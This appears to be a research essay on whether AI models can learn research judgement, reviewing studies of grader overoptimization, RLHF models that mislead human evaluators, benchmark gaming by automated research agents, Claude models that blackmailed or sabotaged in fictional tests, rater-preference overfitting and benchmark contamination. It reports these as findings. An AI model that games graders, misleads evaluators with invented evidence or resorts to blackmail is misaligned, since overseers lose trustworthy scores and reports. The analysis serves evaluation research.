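The trained models scored well, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task and persuade the grader that this was the right response. The models did this even though Liu and colleagues had seen such outputs in early runs and had added a rule against them to the grader's instructions. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several frontier models.

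Gao and colleagues had assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. In this case, the gold score did not reveal the problem. A second grader is a reasonable check for overoptimization, but only if it doesn't share the weakness exploited during training, and both checking graders here came from OpenAI. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers. Such problems are easy to spot when a model has plainly not done the task, but much harder when it has written a plausible research plan.

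### Human graders

A model can also learn to satisfy human graders. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a program that imitates human ratings. The researchers tested how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after this training, using tasks with known correct answers.

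In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One version of the training grader was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and the grader checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had found that people check programs in much the same way.

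The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes per argument, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

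| Task and training grader | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific grader | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general grader | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up performing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become careless. Those answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

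*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The grader never saw the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, only to sound right. Roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions were also cut off.

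Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the story task with the general grader. They used a newer model and gave both the model and the grader the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it was about 50% after the original training. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. The paper does not mention it.

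The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. But when they used the newer model and left the text missing, the grader's score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so some other change must also have mattered. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two set-ups. The error rates in the table still measure how often people misjudged those models, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary training would mislead people.

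For research judgement, the flawed set-up may be more relevant than the corrected one. Someone grading a research proposal has no equivalent of the story to check it against, because the experiment has not been run. If the grader can reward only how convincing a plan sounds, training creates the same incentive to sound convincing. The corrected experiment suggests that this incentive matters much less when the grader can see the evidence.

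### Automated researchers that optimize alignment benchmarks

The studies so far trained a model against one grader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that raise scores on several tests, then checked whether the improvement was real. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

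The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and used small open models that showed them. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received the model's scores and tried again. The agents had the names of the three to five benchmarks that supplied the score, but not their test items.

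A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 27%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

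For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on another benchmark, which was hidden from the agents. From the leading methods, the researchers picked whichever did best on the hidden benchmark for later checks. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained model in almost all comparisons under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns to try to bring out the bad behaviour.

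The Petri audits are the cleanest evidence because the researchers did not use the audit results to select anything in these runs. The hidden benchmarks differ to varying degrees from the ones the agents optimized. The hidden test for prompt injection used a new setting in which the model uses tools. The power-seeking test used other games from one of the benchmarks the agents had optimized, and the privacy test used another part of the privacy benchmark they had optimized. Shallow generalization could therefore produce gains on the power-seeking and privacy tests.

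The mitigation was also only partial on sycophancy, where the full system closed roughly a quarter of the gap in two comparison runs. The methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check meant to reject harmful methods let these through because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

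The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved proposals (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure. The monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so 2.4% is better read as a minimum.

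In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimizing the Petri score this time, and the 65% was the best of many attempts, the result provides little evidence about generalization.

### Research output and research judgement

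These results show that AI agents can produce useful research when feedback is quick and easy to get, which is different from having good judgement before seeing the evidence. The agents scored about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, and a researcher with mediocre judgement could do well under those conditions.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of feedback than of whose first idea was better. New runs that started from a human idea did no better or worse. The starting point hardly matters when a run has 150 chances to correct course, but it matters a great deal to a team that can run only one expensive experiment.

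Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Their safeguards against overoptimization are the main thing that carries over to tests of judgement. They scored each method on several measures, required progress on all of them and kept one measure hidden. When they let agents optimize only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. A developer could train research judgement against experimental outcomes, citation records and expert ratings together, although combining them would help less if they all rewarded the same fashionable ideas.

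### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from Anthropic's own safety training. In earlier tests using fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when this served a goal they had been given. The paper describes attempts to fix this behaviour.

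The researchers first generated scenarios structured like the test. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This only reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the example answers included the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

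Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios similar to those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the models differ in many other ways.

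Training worked better with examples in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and was never tempted itself. Three million words and word fragments of this material reduced bad behaviour on the test as much as 85 million of the test-like scenarios did, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. Using data unlike the test was not enough. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour on the test was 19%, close to where it had started.

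### Why one set of gains generalized and the other did not

The best-supported explanation is the number of different measures. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks from different sources, while the test-like scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* all shared one structure. When Chen and colleagues used a single benchmark and changed little else in their set-up, they saw the same kind of failure that Kutasov and colleagues report.

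The training data also differed. Chen and colleagues banned benchmark data and treated imitating a benchmark's format as cheating, while Kutasov and colleagues deliberately imitated the test's structure. Kutasov and colleagues' success with advice data suggests that this choice mattered, but they changed the content of the answers as well as the situation.

Differences between the audits may explain some of the contrast. For each failure, Chen's Petri audits looked for the same behaviour the benchmarks measured, in new scenarios. The audit in *Teaching Claude Why* covered misaligned behaviour much more broadly. A method that makes a model less sycophantic everywhere would pass the narrower audit but might not change the result of the broader one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one failure can make another worse. The two results could therefore both be right even if the training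 generalized equally far. The models also differed greatly in size and prior training, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

A developer training a model's research judgement faces the same choices. It could generate thousands of pairs like the prompt-injection item and train the model to pick the proposal marked correct. The TASTE score would probably rise, but the developer would then know less about the model's judgement than before. Training on explanations of why one study is worth more than another, drawn from fields unlike those in the test, might generalize better, as the advice data did. To find out, the developer would need to test the model on the full range of research it planned to hand over, not only on questions like TASTE's.

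## What studies of expert raters show about learnable preferences

A model can gain the most from learning its raters' preferences when there are few raters. In two prominent expert-rated tests, a handful of researchers supplied most of the answers. Other researchers have trained models on the preferences of whole fields, as recorded in journal decisions and citation counts. These studies are more directly relevant to research judgement than the experiments with chat assistants and medical questions, although only TASTE covers AI safety proposals.

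### How TASTE turned ratings into an answer key

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. Baig and colleagues filtered these questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One selection criterion was similarity to the human-written proposals, so the fellowship's taste influenced which items the raters saw.

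For each question, four of the ten researchers first rated the proposals alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores. Because the two pairs never met, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's. This is a good design, since one partner giving in can produce agreement within a pair but not between the pairs.

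The table shows the percentage of cases in which a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| Any | 53 | 49 |

Researchers working alone agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. The rise to 68% that Baig and colleagues report reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but that is only about one standard error of the difference. The 68% rests on 58 comparisons, so its standard error is about 6 points, and it is above chance even allowing for its being the highest of six results. Averaging the partners' scores from before the discussion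 gave 57%, which hints that discussion did more than pool two opinions, though the numbers are just as small.

Also requiring the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points had a clearer effect, raising agreement from 64% to 79% among confident judgements on proposals for different questions. These filters, together with the limit of ten pairs per proposal, left the 92 pairs in TASTE, 74 of which compare proposals for different questions.

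Baig and colleagues estimated how well an experienced researcher would do on the final set by drawing each proposal's score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the answer key 77% of the time, excluding seven proposal pairs without a clear preference. The figure was 83% when they counted only proposal pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these. Without the four proposals that appear ten times each, the estimate fell to about 70%. The best model scored 60%, so people probably did better under these conditions, but by an uncertain margin.

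### Two researchers supply most of the answers

Each keyed answer in TASTE comes from a single researcher. Two of the ten researchers, R1 and R3, supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 answers, or 71% of the key, and four supplied none. Before Baig and colleagues capped the number of appearances, R1 had supplied 110 of 166. A filter for confidence favours raters who readily report confidence, which may reflect temperament as much as knowledge. R1's confident judgements on proposals for the same question matched the other pair's 62% of the time.

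If learning R1's preferences raised a model's accuracy on R1's 38 pairs from 60% to 80%, and nothing else changed, the model's overall score would rise by 8 points.

The main version of the test even requires this kind of prediction, as the model is told to predict how one particular researcher scored the proposals and to set its own taste aside. Without examples of that researcher's ratings, the label "R1" is uninformative, so this instruction probably makes little difference to what the model can know, though it may still affect the answers. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

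Some of the raters' preferences were easy to detect. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' own preferences closely followed their views on importance (correlations between 0.56 and 0.83), but those of the researchers who served as raters hardly did. The raters tended to choose the proposals that the models considered more novel (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51), while the models' own choices were almost unrelated to novelty.

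If these novelty scores roughly follow bell curves, always picking the more novel proposal would match the answer key on about 65% to 72% of pairs, beating every model in the main test. The rule might do worse on new pairs, since the estimate comes from the same 92 pairs that revealed the pattern. The researchers had good reason to favour novelty, since they were instructed to penalize ideas that only repeated published work. But a model that had learned only this preference would look like the best judge of research so far, even though it couldn't help a team tell a worthwhile new idea from a pointless one.

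### What models did with example ratings

Baig and colleagues also let models study the raters. They put the ratings for 30 questions into the prompt and tested the models on pairs from the other 15, repeating this with different splits to cover the whole test. The prompt included the proposals, scores, rankings and written comments, with each rater's label attached.

Adding the examples to the scoring instructions raised the scores of 12 of the 19 models and lowered those of six. The average gain was about 3 points, though most of the changes for individual models could be due to chance. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, the highest score any model got on the full test, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%.

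In their written justifications, the models often applied simple rules about the raters' favourite techniques. One justification described R1 as a conservative scorer who mostly gave 3s, marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data and saved rare 4s for concrete security measurements. One of the two proposals would have tested a classifier on categories left out of its training, much like Proposal B for the prompt-injection team. The model wrote that R1 had given a similar proposal a 2, and predicted that R1 would prefer the other proposal. It compared each proposal with R1's record, without discussing what the field would learn from either study.

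Baig and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to the raters and left the examples out of the main test. Their observation is important but informal. They don't count how many justifications relied on such rules, and a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer. The small average gain suggests that the models looked for the raters' preferences but that doing so improved their scores only slightly. Training on thousands of ratings might teach a model these preferences better than including a few hundred in a prompt, and its score would not show that it had learned them.

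### Whether the comparison with people was fair

A reader objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, but the models could not. Since people agreed more than chance only after discussion, he doubted that the results showed models doing worse than human researchers. One of the researchers accepted both facts but defended the comparison, arguing that a capable model should make more efficient use of extra thinking time than of a scripted imitation of a discussion, so it was better to vary how long the models reasoned. He granted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

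That narrower claim is right. Before discussion, even confident researchers who saw a two-point gap between proposals for different questions agreed with the other pair only 59% of the time, about the same as Fable 5's score. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 59% compares one hasty opinion with another. A lone researcher might do better against the revised answers, but Baig and colleagues don't report that result.

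Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could in principle settle these disagreements. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Only this last group looks like taste in the ordinary sense, and a model could learn one rater's weighting without learning whether it leads to better research.

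Another convention in the answer key lowered the models' scores. The instructions told raters to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often rewarded good answers despite seeing the same instructions. With the question visible, Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions and only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared one. Hiding the question raised its score on those 18 pairs to 47%. A developer could raise a model's TASTE score by training it to disregard the question, even though a supervisor who asked the question would presumably want it answered.

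### One main rater in a test of arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a test of conceptual arguments, depends even more on one person. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected short texts that defend a position, paired them with critiques and rated each critique from 0 to 1. They gave each critique an overall score and rated how central the claims it attacks are, how strongly it refutes them, whether its statements are correct and how clear it is.

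In one item, the position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave this critique an overall score of about 0, because the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique objects that calling all her beliefs true already includes a moral claim, and the raters gave it about 1.

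*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LMCA dataset held 1,461 critiques of 560 texts by August 2026. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques, and several colleagues had rated some as well, for 2,140 ratings in all. A model's score on LMCA therefore mostly measures how closely its ratings match Cooper's.

Other experts' ratings match hers fairly well. In the 2025 version, three colleagues' ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.14 to 0.16 on a weighted combination of the scales. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues also had four to six people rate up to 52 critiques independently and then discuss them for seven to eight hours in total. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. In one case, raters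 agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This supports the dataset's premise that experts can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions.

The same exercise provides some evidence that GPT-5 had not simply learned Cooper's preferences. Its ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.206, but from the group's final average by only 0.169. A model that imitated her quirks should have been closer to her than to the group. The evidence is weak because an average of several careful ratings is less noisy than one person's, and so easier to match.

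Cooper and colleagues are more worried about length and style. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and these were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could score well by rating machine-written prose low and favouring long texts in the researchers' style. Cooper and colleagues warn that scoring well in such meaningless ways is probably not very difficult. They hid each critique's source from the raters, who could often guess it anyway.

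Models also influenced which items entered the test. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and selected some on which the judges disagreed. When two judges disagree about a critique, at least one must be wrong, so this selection lowers the scores of the judges involved. It would not lower the score of a later model with different weaknesses in the same way, so part of that model's lead might come from how the researchers chose the items.

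The models' ratings also affected the answer key, because Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest models. Suppose she had made mistakes on 10 of 100 critiques, and a model had made four of the same mistakes. Rechecking the disagreements could correct the other six but would not reveal those four. Each correction would make the key more accurate and also move it closer to the model's ratings. Cooper and colleagues thought that the second look helped far more than seeing the models' ratings. If so, rechecking a random sample would provide much of the benefit without favouring any model.

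Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with ideal judgement would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because expert ratings are noisy. A score well above 85 would warn evaluators that the model was matching details of Cooper's ratings that other experts don't share, probably because it had learned her habits or seen the answers.

### Training on the taste of a whole field

Using the decisions of thousands of people should reduce the influence of any one person's habits. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that individual peer reviewers agree only slightly more than chance would predict, but that journals as a system still sort work fairly consistently. They trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published a paper. The models saw only a short pitch giving the research question and theory,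 without the methods, results, authors or journal.

The best model in each of eight social science fields placed between 55% and 85.5% of pitches in the right tier, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, a small model trained on 4,479 examples scored 59.2%. Leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%. All the test papers appeared after June 2025, and none were in the training data.

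The model's lead over the editors shows that it was better at recovering journal tiers from stripped-down pitches. Editors normally see the methods and results, and they had not practised on thousands of labelled pitches. Each pitch also received only about three expert ratings, so the majority vote was weak. The trained management models had clearly learned something consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.50 to 0.60 with each other, while the human panels scored 0.03 to 0.05.

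It is harder to say whether the models had learned judgement, because fashionable theories and a journal's favourite topics would also help to predict its tier. The researchers wrote the pitches from finished articles, so the framing may also reflect revisions that reviewers at top journals demanded. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for the field's evaluation and do not treat it as true quality. In management, members of the team assigned the 19 journals to tiers themselves. Gong and colleagues report that larger models kept more of their ability in other formats and fields, which suggests that some of the learning was general. But a preference shared by all social science journals would also transfer between fields.

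Citstion-based tests have a similar problem, because models can be trained to predict citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, training on citation pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting the more cited of two papers from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gain extended to unseen fields and to other measures of how a community receives a paper, so the model had not merely memorized which papers were famous. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, perhaps because a capable model already contains a good deal of information about what gets cited.

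Some of the gains among smaller models come from learning to answer consistently. This test, too, requires the right answer in both orders. The smallest model started at 5.3%, far below the 25% that random answers would score, so it must have been choosing mostly by position. After training it scored 61.9%, and part of that improvement must come from choosing by position less often.

The paper answers the charge of imitation with a philosophical argument. It defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high long-term impact, measures impact by expected citations, and cites David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. If the community's verdict is what makes research good, learning to predict that verdict is learning judgement. This may be reasonable for beauty, but whether a prompt-injection defence stops new attacks doesn't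 depend on the community's verdict, and a paper proposing a defence that fails can still gather hundreds of citations.

The researchers then used the trained judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each prompt, this model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is training against a grader, so it risks overoptimization. The new ideas also have no citations against which to check the judge's choices.

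Benchmark results provide an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* used 11,488 pairs of ideas, each with a shared research goal, and labelled them by which idea performed better on a benchmark. Models with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after fine-tuning, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, which draws on the same kind of records, instructed the model that extracted the ideas to leave out all evaluations, comparisons and benefits, which should keep the results out of the descriptions.

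A gain on this test is the best evidence of judgement among these studies, because a model can't achieve it by matching a rater's preferences. The gain could still come from shallow regularities, for example if newer or more complicated methods usually score higher on published benchmarks. Models trained to explain their reasoning reached only 71.35%. Gong and colleagues similarly found that training models to reason before answering worked less well than training them on the answers directly. The best predictors may rely partly on patterns they can't describe, which makes it hard to check whether those patterns are good reasons.

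The titles of *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026), on ideas tailored to a researcher's taste, indicate that some researchers now treat individual taste as a goal in its own right. This could make a good personal assistant, but if the same researcher supplied a test's answer key, the test would measure how well the assistant fitted that researcher.

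### Scoring with raters whose labels nobody has used

Suppose a researcher has rated 100 pairs of proposals, and a model matches 60 of the answers. In 40 of the pairs, exactly one proposal tests a defence on categories left out of its tuning. The researcher likes this technique and prefers that proposal in 32 of the 40. An equally experienced panel thinks the technique is often a waste of money and prefers that proposal in only 16. The model also matches 60 of the panel's answers. With either set of answers, it matches 24 of these 40 pairs and 36 of the other 60.

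Now the model learns the first researcher's liking and picks the technique every time. Its scores become:

| | First researcher's key | Second panel's key |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preference | 60 | 60 |
| After learning the preference | 68 | 52 |

In general, if a technique distinguishes the proposals in a share s of the pairs, the score changes by s(p − a), where p is how often the key favours the technique and a is the model's earlier accuracy on those pairs. Here the score rises by 8 points under the first key, 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6), and falls by 8 points under the second, 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6). New items rated by the first researcher would show the same gain as the old ones, so keeping half of the test private would not reveal the problem.

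An evaluator can test whether a model has learned its raters' preferences by recruiting fresh raters, whose labels nobody has used to train the model, fill its prompt, fit a grader or choose between versions. Both groups rate the same new items, and the evaluator scores the model against each group's ratings, before and after training. If the score rises only against the original raters' ratings, the model has learned those raters' preferences. The evaluator needs the scores from before training because fresh raters may be less careful, which would lower any model's score.

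The pairs on which the two groups disagree are the most informative, because on the rest a model gets the same mark whichever group's ratings are used as the key. TASTE allows a small version of this check. The majority of the researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with the key on 63 pairs, disagreed on 16 and were undecided on 13. Fable 5 matched the key on 64% of the agreed pairs and 56% of the disputed ones. Over all 79, it matched the key about 49 times and the other researchers about 47 times. This gives no sign that it had learned the habits of R1 or anyone else in particular, as expected, since it had seen no example ratings. Baig and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for models that had seen example ratings, where it would be more interesting.

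Sixteen disputed pairs are too few to show much. An evaluator would need about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that sides with the original raters 65% of the time rather than half the time. At TASTE's rate of disagreement, finding that many would require two sets of ratings on nearly 500 pairs, which would take far more expert time than the original test.

The choice of fresh raters also limits what the check can find. All ten researchers in TASTE came from two organizations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and new raters from the same places would probably share many of their assumptions. Raters from elsewhere would expose more of these assumptions, but might also disagree because they know less about the subject. Even a gain that holds up with very different experts could reflect a fashion they all follow, and only the results of the research itself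 can rule that out.

### When matching experts is enough

Learning what good researchers prefer is still useful. Baig and colleagues argue that a model which predicts expert judgements well could replace researchers' feedback in real work and speed up safety research. A supervisor with 200 proposals to read might use a model to pick the 20 she would like best. If her taste is good, the model's choices will be too, whether or not it understands her reasons. Students often begin the same way, by learning what their supervisor will object to.

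Gong and colleagues show that their models were more often right when they were more confident, so an editor could accept the confident predictions and read the remaining pitches herself. This works as long as someone keeps checking that the confident predictions are accurate enough to accept.

The argument weakens as people stop checking. The supervisor can notice when the model keeps sending her the same kind of project, and she can change her mind when a technique she disliked starts to work. Baig and colleagues asked their raters to judge every proposal as though the date were 1 February 2026, so the answer key records what ten people thought was promising at that time. R1's low opinion of synthetic data may have been sensible then. If better methods make such data reliable, R1 can revise that opinion after reading a few papers. Without anyone checking, a model that learned only the dislike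 would go on rejecting good projects unnoticed.

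## How developers have used tests meant to be held out

Whether models learn the habits of TASTE's raters depends partly on what developers do with the test. Baig and colleagues suggest using it as a held-out evaluation for training methods that aim to improve research judgement, and they share the data with AI safety researchers on request. When they announced TASTE on LessWrong, a reader objected that building it was almost the same as building a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could then use to keep adjusting its models until their scores rose. Two of the three researchers behind TASTE work at Anthropic, so the company presumably has the test items.

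One of the researchers replied that laboratories probably vary their training pipelines (the whole process of making a model, including the data, training methods and settings) and keep those that score well. The researcher doubted that raising scores on TASTE would improve research taste much in general, since models would probably be much stronger already if gains on one hard-to-verify test carried over well to others. However, the researcher conceded a risk that laboratories with a large collection of such tests could select techniques that generalize to tests they had kept aside.

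The reader seems to have been worried about faster AI progress, and weak transfer is reassuring there. But it also weakens the test's validity, because selection would produce only shallow generalization. The argument for weak transfer is indirect, because it assumes that laboratories have already optimized for tests of this kind, which outsiders can't check.

### Selecting pipelines without training on the items

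Suppose a developer builds four models with four different pipelines and scores each on TASTE. One pipeline happens to include many book and film reviews that praise originality, so its model favours whichever proposal looks more novel. TASTE's raters also tended to prefer the more novel proposals, so this model gets the highest score. Another pipeline makes its model better at noticing when an experiment cannot answer the question it was designed for, but few TASTE pairs depend on that skill, and the developer drops that pipeline.

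Although no model has trained on a TASTE item or seen a rating, the raters' preference has still shaped the model that the developer keeps, because the developer used the score to choose between pipelines. The developer will probably build its next model by modifying the winning pipeline, so the lean towards novelty carries over, and the next round of selection can strengthen it.

Selection usually has a weaker effect than direct training, because the developer can only choose among pipelines that someone has thought of, and a choice among four reveals at most two bits about the test. But selection is harder to detect. A search of the training data for TASTE items would find nothing, and the developer could truthfully say that it had never trained on the test.

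If a developer runs TASTE on every candidate method, the test is no longer held out, because the scores guide the developer's decisions. The researcher on LessWrong hoped that TASTE would mainly reduce uncertainty about how good models' judgement is on hard-to-verify questions. It does this best if developers settle on a method before they run the test, but the researcher guessed that laboratories would run it while still choosing a method.

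That guess fits what some developers report about their own work. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer typically finishes with several candidate models that differ in settings or later training. The candidates perform about equally well overall but excel at different tasks. The developer makes the final choice by compromising across many tests, and a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can sway it.

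The cases below come from programming, mathematics and general chat. There is no comparable public account of a developer selecting models by a test of research judgement, so any lessons for research judgement are drawn by analogy.

### A programming test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected and released in August 2024. Each is based on an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the old code, and its change has to pass tests it cannot see. Developers widely reported their models' scores on the benchmark when they launched them.

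In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions because the tests required a particular implementation or a feature that the description never mentioned.

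The audit also led OpenAI to suspect contamination, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the hidden tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. That fact is in Django's release notes, so the model could have learned it without seeing the test item or its solution.

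OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, over 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers, so for the strongest cases OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

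OpenAI does not say how many problems showed strong signs of contamination or estimate how far the leaks raised any model's score, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on GPT-5.2's score. The 31 suspicious problems make up 6.2% of the test. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them with leaked knowledge, they added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). The true figure could be higher, because leaks may also have helped with ordinary problems, or lower, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by good guessing.

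The faulty tests lowered scores. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, a model without leaked knowledge could score at most about 84%. As models approached that limit, further gains depended increasingly on knowing details that the descriptions left out.

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests of AI models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The contamination could have happened without anyone cheating, because the problems and solutions were on public websites that developers routinely use for training data. OpenAI reported contamination in its own models as well as its competitors', but it does not say whether it had also used the scores to choose between training methods.

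### A mathematics test whose funder had the answers

FrontierMath was meant to avoid this problem by keeping its questions off the internet. Epoch AI commissioned hundreds of original problems from mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024. When OpenAI presented o3 that December and claimed a record score, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project but did not yet explain what access OpenAI had.

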